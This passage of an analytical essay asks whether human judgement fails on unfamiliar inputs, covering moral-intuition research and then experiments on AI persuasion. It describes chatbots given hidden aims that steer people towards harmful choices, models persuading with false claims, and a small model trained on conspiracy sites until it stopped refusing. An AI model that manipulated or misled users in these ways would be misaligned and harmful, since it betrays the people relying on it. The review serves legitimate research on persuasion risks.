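Hall's participants seem not to have noticed that they were overeating. They stopped when they felt about as full as they did on the other diet, but by then they had eaten more. The signal that tells people when to stop eating had failed. They didn't have to decide that the food was worth gaining weight for, and nothing suggests that they came to value health less.

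Dicken and colleagues found some evidence of giving in to cravings. Participants reported how well they could resist food, including one that each had said they craved. Their control improved more on the minimally processed diet than on the ultra-processed one. A person who struggles to resist a biscuit presumably still thinks she shouldn't eat it, so her value judgement is working and something else overrides it.

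Researchers could test whether food also distorts people's judgement by telling them exactly what each diet does to their weight and asking which they would choose for the next year. A person who picks the ultra-processed diet knowing this may care more about flavour or convenience than about a kilogram of body weight, in which case she has made no mistake by the standard of the well-informed adviser.

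Calling a response a "mismatch" means judging it by whether it serves reproduction, which tends to hide whether people would themselves consider it an error. Couples who use contraception, for example, frustrate the function that sexual desire evolved to serve, but few of them would call that an error. The diet trials are good evidence that an evolved response can misfire on new inputs, but much weaker evidence that people's considered values can.

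### A push and a switch

Moral intuitions are a better test, because an intuition that an act is wrong is already a value judgement. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene compares them to a camera's automatic settings, which are quick and usually good. He argues that people should switch to slow, conscious reasoning in unfamiliar situations, as a photographer should switch to manual for an unusual subject.

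His best-known evidence comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to put a heavy man in its path, which will kill him. In experiments Greene and colleagues published in 2009, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off a footbridge by hand, while 63% approved of pressing a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The same people live and die in each version, so an automatic alarm about pushing people seems to account for much of the difference.

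In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene argues more generally that automatic responses can work well only if genetic evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them. If none of these has given us adequate experience with a problem, he says a reliable automatic response to it would be a "cognitive miracle". He concludes that we should rely less on intuition and more on reasoning for such problems.

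This is close to Dai's view, but it is hard to say which problems qualify. Pushing people off high places is not new, and both evolution and upbringing have taught us not to do it. The unfamiliar part of the footbridge case is the guarantee that the push will save five lives. In real life nobody could be sure of that, and a person who felt sure would probably be wrong. The alarm may therefore be right about almost every push anyone will ever consider, and wrong only when a story stipulates that guarantee.

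Reasoning isn't obviously safer either. A reader of Dai's posts saw instincts as a check on dangerous reasoning, since people have reasoned their way to killing whole classes of their fellow citizens despite instincts against it. Greene's argument explains why intuition should be unreliable on new problems, but it doesn't show that reasoning does better on them. Reasoning about value also needs starting points, which may themselves be intuitions.

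### How far does an evolutionary argument reach?

Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) also starts from the trolley problem. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction against close-range violence but not against throwing a switch. Singer thinks that how long a method of killing has existed can't matter morally. He concludes that we should discount the intuition against pushing someone and keep the judgement that it is better for one person to die than five.

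The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the evolutionary story adds nothing to Singer's argument. Singer needs the premise that it makes no moral difference whether you push someone or press a switch, and facts about our ancestors can't establish that. Anyone who accepts the premise already has a reason to distrust the intuition, and the evolutionary history could at most explain why people make the mistake.

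Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, without relying on any particular moral judgement. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with moral truths, our values could match them only by an astonishing coincidence. If selection did lead us towards those truths, we need an explanation of why grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, namely that our ancestors valued their children because people who did so had more surviving descendants, whether or not children really are valuable.

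Street concludes that value depends on what we care about, not that all our values are mistaken. On her view, there is no independent standard that our values could fail to meet, so her argument supports Dai less than it may seem to. Like other debunking arguments, it also applies to familiar values, and it gives no reason to expect our values to fail more in unfamiliar situations.

Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that arguments like Singer's discredit too much. If an evolutionary origin discredits the intuition against pushing, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad, which has an equally clear evolutionary explanation. Then the case for saving the five fails too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that selection can't easily explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because caring for distant strangers doesn't help people spread their genes. But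 an impartial person also needs a view about what is good for those strangers, and if that view includes the belief that pain is bad, Kahane's objection still applies.

Greene's version avoids this objection better than Singer's. Greene argues that intuitions, including evolved ones, are reliable in the kinds of situations that trained them, so his argument gives no reason to distrust our judgement of everyday pain.

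### Strange cases and trained feelings

Philosophers often test their theories on invented cases, but Edouard Machery thinks they should mostly stop doing so and suspend judgement instead. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that the typical thought experiment makes judgement unreliable because it describes something unusual, separates things that go together in ordinary life, and mixes the relevant facts with vivid but irrelevant ones. In Judith Thomson's case, for example, you wake up in a hospital bed connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Machery points to experiments in which verdicts on such cases varied with people's backgrounds and with how the experimenters presented the case. Even philosophers' verdicts can depend on the order of the cases.

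One answer is that strange cases are useful because they separate factors that usually occur together. A physicist who wants to know whether a feather falls as fast as a hammer removes the air, although no one lives in a vacuum. But the physicist's instruments have been tested in other ways and can be checked against one another, whereas a philosopher judging a strange case has only the judgement itself. Machery's advice mostly doesn't affect ordinary moral judgement, so he agrees with Dai about unfamiliar situations without claiming that people are hopeless in general.

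Peter Railton has the most developed reply to these arguments. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that feelings belong to a system that learns by predicting how things will turn out and correcting itself when it is wrong, so intuitions are not just fixed responses. For example, an experienced lawyer may sense that a line of questioning is losing the jury well before she can say why. She has learned this unease from years of cases rather than inheriting it as a reflex.

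A well-known card game shows the sort of learning he has in mind. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large prizes but lose money overall, and the other two pay small prizes but make money overall. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before choosing from them, before they could explain what was wrong with them. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that they usually did know which decks were better. That weakens the claim that players sense which decks are bad before they know it, but they still learned quickly in a game their ancestors never played.

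Railton's reply works well against the idea that moral intuition is stuck in the Stone Age. It also implies a limit, because experience can only correct our intuitions if we find out when they were wrong. The card player sees her losses, but someone who chooses the wrong career, votes for a cruel law or deletes a mind may never find out that it was a mistake. Railton gives imagination an important role, but we can only imagine the results using what we already know. So he and Greene agree more than they seem to, and disagree mainly about how often ordinary experience has prepared us for a new problem.

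### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Large numbers are one kind of unfamiliar input that researchers can study directly. Our ancestors didn't have to decide how much they cared about 200,000 of something. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to shopping centres in Georgia how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

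| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

When the number of birds was a hundred times larger, people offered a tenth more money on average. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and base their offer on how much they care about that image, which is the same however many birds there are.

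Critics point out that Exxon paid for the study as part of a legal battle after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an interest in showing that such surveys can't measure environmental damage. The economist Michael Hanemann complained in 1994 that people had filled in the forms quickly in shopping centres. The forms also described the three losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a sensible reader might have concluded that all three were small. Richard Carson reviewed other surveys in 1997 and found that people usually offer more money for larger benefits.

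Carson's point is less reassuring than it sounds, because a survey passes his test if people offer detectably more for the larger good. With a large enough sample, an extra $8 for 198,000 more birds would pass. But people who name a sum may be deciding how much to give to a decent cause rather than what the birds are worth, and that amount may not depend on the number of birds. And because each person was asked about only one number of birds, nobody gave two conflicting answers.

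The survey shows that a policymaker can't use these people's answers to judge how much better it is to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, but it doesn't prove that any of them valued the birds wrongly. If people feel no more strongly about a large disaster than a small one, they have to do arithmetic to see the difference, and most don't unless something prompts them.

### How often does wording change a moral verdict?

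Rewording the same case is a cleaner test, because the facts stay the same. In the most famous example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When that option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

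That is an unusually large effect. In *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed the studies that philosophers had used to argue that moral intuitions are unreliable. She estimated that on average about 80% of verdicts would have been the same whichever wording people saw. Many philosophers had looked only at whether the effects were statistically significant. She asked the more useful question of how likely the wording was to change a person's verdict.

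Estimates of this kind start from the difference between two groups. Suppose 70% of one group approve of an act, and 50% of another group approve when it is described differently. Then at least 20% of people would change their answer if the wording changed. The true share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. In this example it could be as high as 80%, though it would be odd for so many people to react to the same words in opposite ways.

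A later and much larger review suggests that the typical effect is smaller still. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with almost 50,000 participants, in which the wording stressed either the good or the bad results of an option. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With an effect of 0.22, a random person who saw the more favourable wording would judge the option more favourably than a random person who saw the other wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

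These figures don't fully support either side. Many of the test cases were exotic and most verdicts survived rewording, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people make sense only in a tiny range of situations. But a verdict that survives rewording can still be wrong. And if one verdict in five changes with a wording that a researcher simply thought of, someone who tested thousands of wordings could presumably change more. The figures also don't compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. If wording swayed verdicts on copied minds much more than verdicts on broken promises, that would be direct evidence for Dai's view.

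### May you switch off the game?

Dai asks whether you may shut down the game with seemingly sentient creatures, with or without saving it. Dai also asks whether the answer changes if you keep only a seed, a number from which the computer could recreate exactly the same creatures, or if an identical copy of the game is running on the same machine. Another question is whether you owe the creatures happier lives than they would have had anyway.

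Dai's questions are difficult because they change one part of death at a time. When an animal dies, its experiences end, nobody can bring it back, and the world loses a unique individual. These things have always happened together, so we couldn't learn from evolution or experience which of them makes death bad. A classifier whose training images show cows only on grass has the same problem with a cow on a beach, because those images don't establish whether the animal or the grass matters.

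We could try to settle them with a principle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that the wrong lies in irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives that the rest of society can't replace. Dai was very unsure, but leaned towards the principle that it matters whether the creatures' future experiences would be more good than bad.

| What you do | If irreplaceable loss is what matters | If the creatures' experience is what matters |
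|---|---|---|
| Shut the game down without saving it | Wrong | Wrong if their future would be good, permissible if it would be bad |
| Save it and resume later | Permissible | Permissible, since they lose no experience |
| Save it and never resume | Permissible, as long as someone still could | The same as shutting it down |
| Keep only the seed | Depends on whether a seed preserves them | The same as shutting it down, unless someone uses the seed |
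| Shut down one of two identical copies | Permissible | Depends on whether two identical lives count twice |

Dai challenged Aaronson's principle with an even stranger case. Two creatures live on separate computers, and their only connection is a button that lets one creature blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The creature with the button never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing irreplaceable by pressing it. The principle therefore allows it to press the button, which seemed wrong to Dai. Under the principle, it also wouldn't matter whether a creature was suffering terribly, as long as others could still learn from it.

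Most readers will probably agree with him, but his objection relies on an intuition about simulated creatures on isolated computers. If we can't trust gut feelings about the game, it is unclear why we can trust them about the button. The button case may be less unfamiliar than it looks, because killing a stranger for a small reward is an old crime and suffering is familiar to everyone. If so, an unfamiliar situation can contain familiar parts, and we may still judge those parts well.

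Whether people's intuitions about the game are wrong, absent or in conflict seems to depend on the question. Many people asked whether to shut the game down unsaved will feel torn between the thought that it is only a game and the thought that it would be a massacre. Part of that conflict is about whether the creatures are conscious, which isn't a question of values, and someone who learned the answer might no longer feel torn. Most people probably have no intuition about whether a seed is as good as a saved file. If they have to answer, they may say whatever comes to mind, and the person asking would be wrong to treat that answer as one of their values.

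An intuition about the game would be an error in the most worrying sense only if it were firm and also failed some standard. To look for such errors, researchers could ask a large group the questions, record how sure each person was, and repeat the survey a month later. People with no intuition should give unsure answers that change at random. People with conflicting intuitions should feel strongly but hesitate, and reminding them of one side should sway them. The researchers could then show half the group the creatures as moving dots and the other half as small animals with round faces and large eyes, while giving everyone the same description of the creatures' minds. If the first group were sure that shutting the game down was fine and the second were sure that it was murder, at least one group would be confidently wrong, and the difference in their answers would come from how the creatures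 were drawn.

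## How far can persuasion push people's judgements?

Election campaigns spend large sums on changing people's minds and have had generations to learn what works. If people were easy to persuade, we would expect campaigns to change how they vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found that, on average, contact from a campaign had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which gave them ten times as much evidence about personal contact, and the average effect was again zero.

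Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in only two rare circumstances. When campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately, they found an effect, but it faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters. Working America, which conducted the new experiments, used early ones to learn which voters responded, and those voters stayed persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

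Working America searched for people who suited its message, whereas an attacker would usually start with the people and search for a message that works on them. Working America's success also doesn't show that it misled anybody.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) that evolution should have made people hard to fool, because those who believed whatever they were told would often have come to harm. He cites experiments in which people check a message against what they already believe, and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he calls this "open vigilance" and concludes that it makes us largely immune to mass persuasion.

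Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that Mercier underestimates how successful self-interested manipulators are. According to Harkness (2020), Mercier himself thinks our sense of whom to trust evolved in a world where people knew one another for years and could test new ideas against experience. It works less well for scientific claims, which usually come from strangers and often sound implausible, so we have to fall back on judging the arguments.

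That is a distribution shift in the abilities that are supposed to protect us. Vigilance, as Mercier describes it, is also open to good arguments, so it protects people only to the extent that they can tell good arguments from bad ones that look similar.

### Champion debaters against a chatbot

A conversation gives a persuader more chances than a leaflet does, and chatbots can hold conversations with millions of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes language models, the programs behind chatbots, more persuasive, using three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Model size and personalised messages seemed to matter less.

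*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared several leading models with skilled people, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

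The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
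| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

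The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies made much more difference. These normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

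This suggests that the AI won because it could supply more material, not because it had arguments that nobody else had thought of. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI even though they made only about five checkable claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase after coaching.

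In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said, at least with small sums.

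Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

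These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. If the effect then fades over several months, a campaign that reaches people early will have little influence on how they vote.

### Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

People who change their minds after hearing 37 relevant facts may be reasoning well, but only if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims made by the models in their experiments and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. We would expect this if persuasion depends on how many claims a model makes, and training rewards persuasion without penalising errors.

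In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Participants' ratings of how much their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

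This is a problem for Mercier's view, or at least for applying it to chatbots. Participants didn't know who they were talking to, so they couldn't judge the source, and many probably knew too little about the policy to notice a false figure. Knowledge helped somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

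Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might simply have a better chance of including something that matters to the listener. Either would be a sensible response to true information. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. That is usually fair when the speaker is a person, because someone who can produce a dozen relevant facts on the spot probably knows the subject. A language model can produce three dozen for either side, so the number is no longer good evidence of a strong case. If people keep relying on it, they are making the same sort of error as someone who trusts a swindler because he seems confident.

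These comparisons between true and false claims are limited because nobody assigned the claims at random. The false claims might have been more vivid or more relevant than the true ones, for example. A stronger test is to have a model argue for a conclusion we know is false.

### Arguing for and against conspiracies

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each of 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then discussed it with a language model that tried to change their mind. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was a large change, but mostly in the right direction. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends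 this work to conspiracy theories about events that are still developing.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had some models argue for conspiracy theories and others argue against them. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them.

Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for them, and correcting people afterwards reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Talking to a debunking model greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while talking to a conspiracy-promoting model had little effect on them. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory.

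Instructing the model to say only accurate things also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that the protection comes from the requirement to be accurate. Far more true facts count against a false theory than for it, so a persuader who has to stick to the truth will soon run out of material. A persuader who can invent facts avoids this problem, and listeners, like the citizen who heard false figures about the tax, don't generally seem to hold persuaders to the truth.

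Costello and colleagues' participants were judging what had happened, though, not what was good. Someone who wrongly comes to believe that a government staged an attack may hate that government without any change in her values, because she would presumably have hated any government that really did such a thing.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot can get people to make bad choices. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist or that the buyer didn't need, and the harmful ways of coping included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

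Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help. Another secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
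|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful choices about money, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

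People had trouble telling the assistants apart. In the money problems, 97.5% of those with the helpful assistant found it helpful, as did 86.8% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim. In the same problems, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without prompting when the assistant used the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

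This is some of the clearest evidence that a persuader can lead people into error, because the researchers had decided in advance which option was best. But the problems were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose and couldn't look up a product or ask a friend. Someone misled into choosing one of the made-up products has a false belief, like the citizen with the false figures. The emotional problems are closer to value judgements, since they concern how to treat oneself and other people, but it is less certain that the researchers' answers to them are right for everyone.

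### Persuasion without a worse choice

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment with different results. A persuader tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development. The researchers told each listener which of these to like or dislike, and paid a dollar each time the listener chose the best proposal by those preferences. This let them calculate how good every choice was.

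The persuader knew all the effects of the proposals, but the listener knew only some. Moore and colleagues designed the game so that the listener would first prefer one proposal, would switch to a second after learning all the effects, and would choose the persuader's favourite only after learning two particular effects. The persuader therefore had to reveal some of the effects and hide the rest.

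OpenAI's model o3 persuaded 51% of listeners when it couldn't see their preferences, and humans persuaded 34%. Moore and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational program given the same information would have been persuaded only 2% of the time, whether by o3 or by a human.

This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it sounds, because the listeners' choices were almost never worse than the program's. They made the same choice 61% of the time, a different but equally good one 20%, and a better one 19%. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always stuck with its first choice, while people often did what the persuader wanted. Sometimes the persuader's favourite also turned out to be better for the listener.

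Two facts make this less reassuring. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the listener hadn't chosen correctly before the conversation began, so the people who remained were probably more careful than average. The listeners also earned an average bonus of only nine cents, which means they rarely found the best proposal. Even a rational program would have missed it if nobody had mentioned the crucial facts. A persuader who controls what someone hears can lead them to a bad choice even if they reason correctly.

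### Can a chatbot change someone's moral outlook?

Few experiments have measured moral judgement directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The deontological version reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, while the utilitarian version favoured whatever did the most good overall.

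In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

Every dilemma described a harmful act. In ten of them the act would do more good than harm, so rules and consequences pointed in opposite directions. In the other ten the act would achieve too little to justify it, so both approaches rejected it. Researchers can use the difference to estimate the strength of each inclination separately. If *A* is the share of acts that someone rejects when both approaches reject them, and *B* is the share she rejects when the two conflict, the standard formulas are:

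utilitarian inclination *U* = *A* − *B*

deontological inclination = *B* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both approaches condemn, and five of the ten on which they conflict, has a utilitarian inclination of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Her deontological inclination is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. It is useful to measure the two separately because a person might approve of a harmful act either because she cares a lot about its benefits or because she cares little about the rule it breaks.

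Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, a random person who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot would have a stronger utilitarian inclination than a random person from the other group about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. Two weeks later, the figure was still about 70%. For the deontological inclination, the equivalent figures were 74% and 65%.

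Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have simply remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. Testing them on new dilemmas would show whether their general outlook had changed.

The second experiment partly does this. In it, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, alone or with one of the chatbots, and then said whether they would support 11 new policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. In the researchers' statistical model, talking to the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which made them less willing to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of the policies.

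Discussing invented dilemmas might affect how people would vote on guns and vaccines, even though the chatbots never brought up those topics. However, these figures are estimates of an indirect effect, not simple differences in support between the groups, and they depend on the assumption that people's moral inclinations cause their views on policy. Lyu and colleagues also asked about the policies in the same session, so we don't know whether any effect lasted.

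It is also unclear whether anyone made a mistake. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so if one of these two moral outlooks is closer to the truth, about half of the participants were pushed away from it. But someone who hears one side of an unsettled philosophical argument, and leans towards that side for a few weeks, may be responding sensibly to what she has heard. Researchers could test this by having everyone talk to both chatbots in random order. If people still agreed with whichever chatbot they talked to first, their moral views would depend on the order of the conversations, which is irrelevant to which outlook is right.

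### Does it help to know the target?

If each person had their own weak points, a persuader who knew a lot about someone should do much better than one who knew nothing. The evidence is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising messages mattered less than training and instructions. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to use the same strategy of providing information, and the models beat human persuaders on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of people examined.

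An experiment with 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), looks more favourable to personalisation. In it, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. But the persuader and the information both differed, so we can't tell how much the information contributed. When Dalmiere and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ages, politics and most important values of participants in their own experiment, its texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones.

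Moore and colleagues tested the value of such information more directly by showing some persuaders what their listeners wanted and knew. Against the rational program, this raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. When the listeners were people with assigned preferences, the rate rose from 51% to 66%, which could have been chance. When people used their own preferences, it rose from 43% to 94%, but these figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had originally excluded.

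People differ in how easily they change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of the 84 people in this analysis shifted by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The others shifted by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. The method sorts people into groups even if there is no natural gap between them, so how easily people are persuaded may actually vary continuously.

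The people who hardly moved had only one conversation of four messages each, so a different approach might have worked on them. The experiments on personalisation also don't fully test person-specific inputs, because knowing someone's age and politics is very different from trying thousands of messages on that person and keeping the ones that work. They do suggest that a persuader doesn't need to know much about someone, since the same general approach works on many different people.

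Moore, Goodman and colleagues also had GPT-5 argue with 106 people about decisions in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. These arguments changed people's opinions significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. Decisions like this depend on what a person values, so the finding is more relevant to Dai's worry than most studies of political opinion are. But nobody knows which decisions would have been better for the people in the study.

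### Does more optimisation keep working?

The 2025 training that made models more persuasive was a kind of search. As Dalmiere and colleagues describe it, a model wrote several possible replies and a second model, trained as a judge, picked the one to send. This search therefore also used a machine as a substitute for people. An increase in persuasiveness of up to 51% is substantial, but it would only turn a ten-point shift into one of about 15 points.

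Dalmiere and colleagues tested the effect of further training on a small language model. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments. In the experiment, 835 people read texts from one of these versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

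The average shift in opinion was 0.10 after the conspiracy training, 0.18 after the training on arguments and 0.19 after the final stage, compared with 0.06 for the neutral text. Training on good examples helped, but the final stage made no measurable difference. The researchers used the same collection of arguments for both of these stages, so the model may have already learned all it could from that collection. New data might have produced further gains.

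Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If this pattern continued, an AI would need about 2,700 claims to move people by 30 points. In a 14-minute conversation, that would be more than three claims a second, which is faster than anyone could read. Adding more claims must therefore stop working at some point, although a search might find some other way to persuade people.

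A search also needs something to test its messages on. Researchers often use a language model to play the part of a person, but Moore and colleagues found that these simulated people don't change their minds the way real people do. Even a naive persuader swayed them too easily, and which AI looked most persuasive depended on which simulation the researchers used. Someone who optimised messages against such a simulation would partly be finding weaknesses that real people don't have.

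This protection may not last. Moore and colleagues built a better simulation that tracks how a person's beliefs support one another and adjusts those beliefs after each argument. When a language model rated how human the conversations seemed, this simulation scored 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulation. An attacker would want this kind of substitute for real people, though the scores don't prove that messages optimised on it would work on them.

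Most of these experiments also optimised a single conversation, whereas many people talk to a chatbot every day. One conversation left an effect of about two points after several months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

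## What do cult recruitment and similar cases show?

Persuasion experiments usually last minutes and their effects mostly fade within months, whereas a religious movement can spend weeks trying to persuade a recruit to commit for life. Dai named cults, Nazism and conspiracy theories as possible cases of people successfully exploiting one another's weak points. He thought feelings and explicit reasoning normally check each other, which often protects people from exploitation by other humans. But the check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, or if a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other.

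Nazism is hard to learn from. It drew in millions, so if it worked by exploiting a weakness in judgement, a great many people share that weakness. But Germans also had other reasons to go along with the regime, such as fear and ambition, and a frightened man who salutes hasn't necessarily changed his mind about anything. We would need to know how many people heard the same message under no threat and turned it down. For cults, sociologists have actually counted the refusals. (They usually prefer the term "new religious movement", because "cult" has become an insult.)

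### From the first workshop to lasting membership

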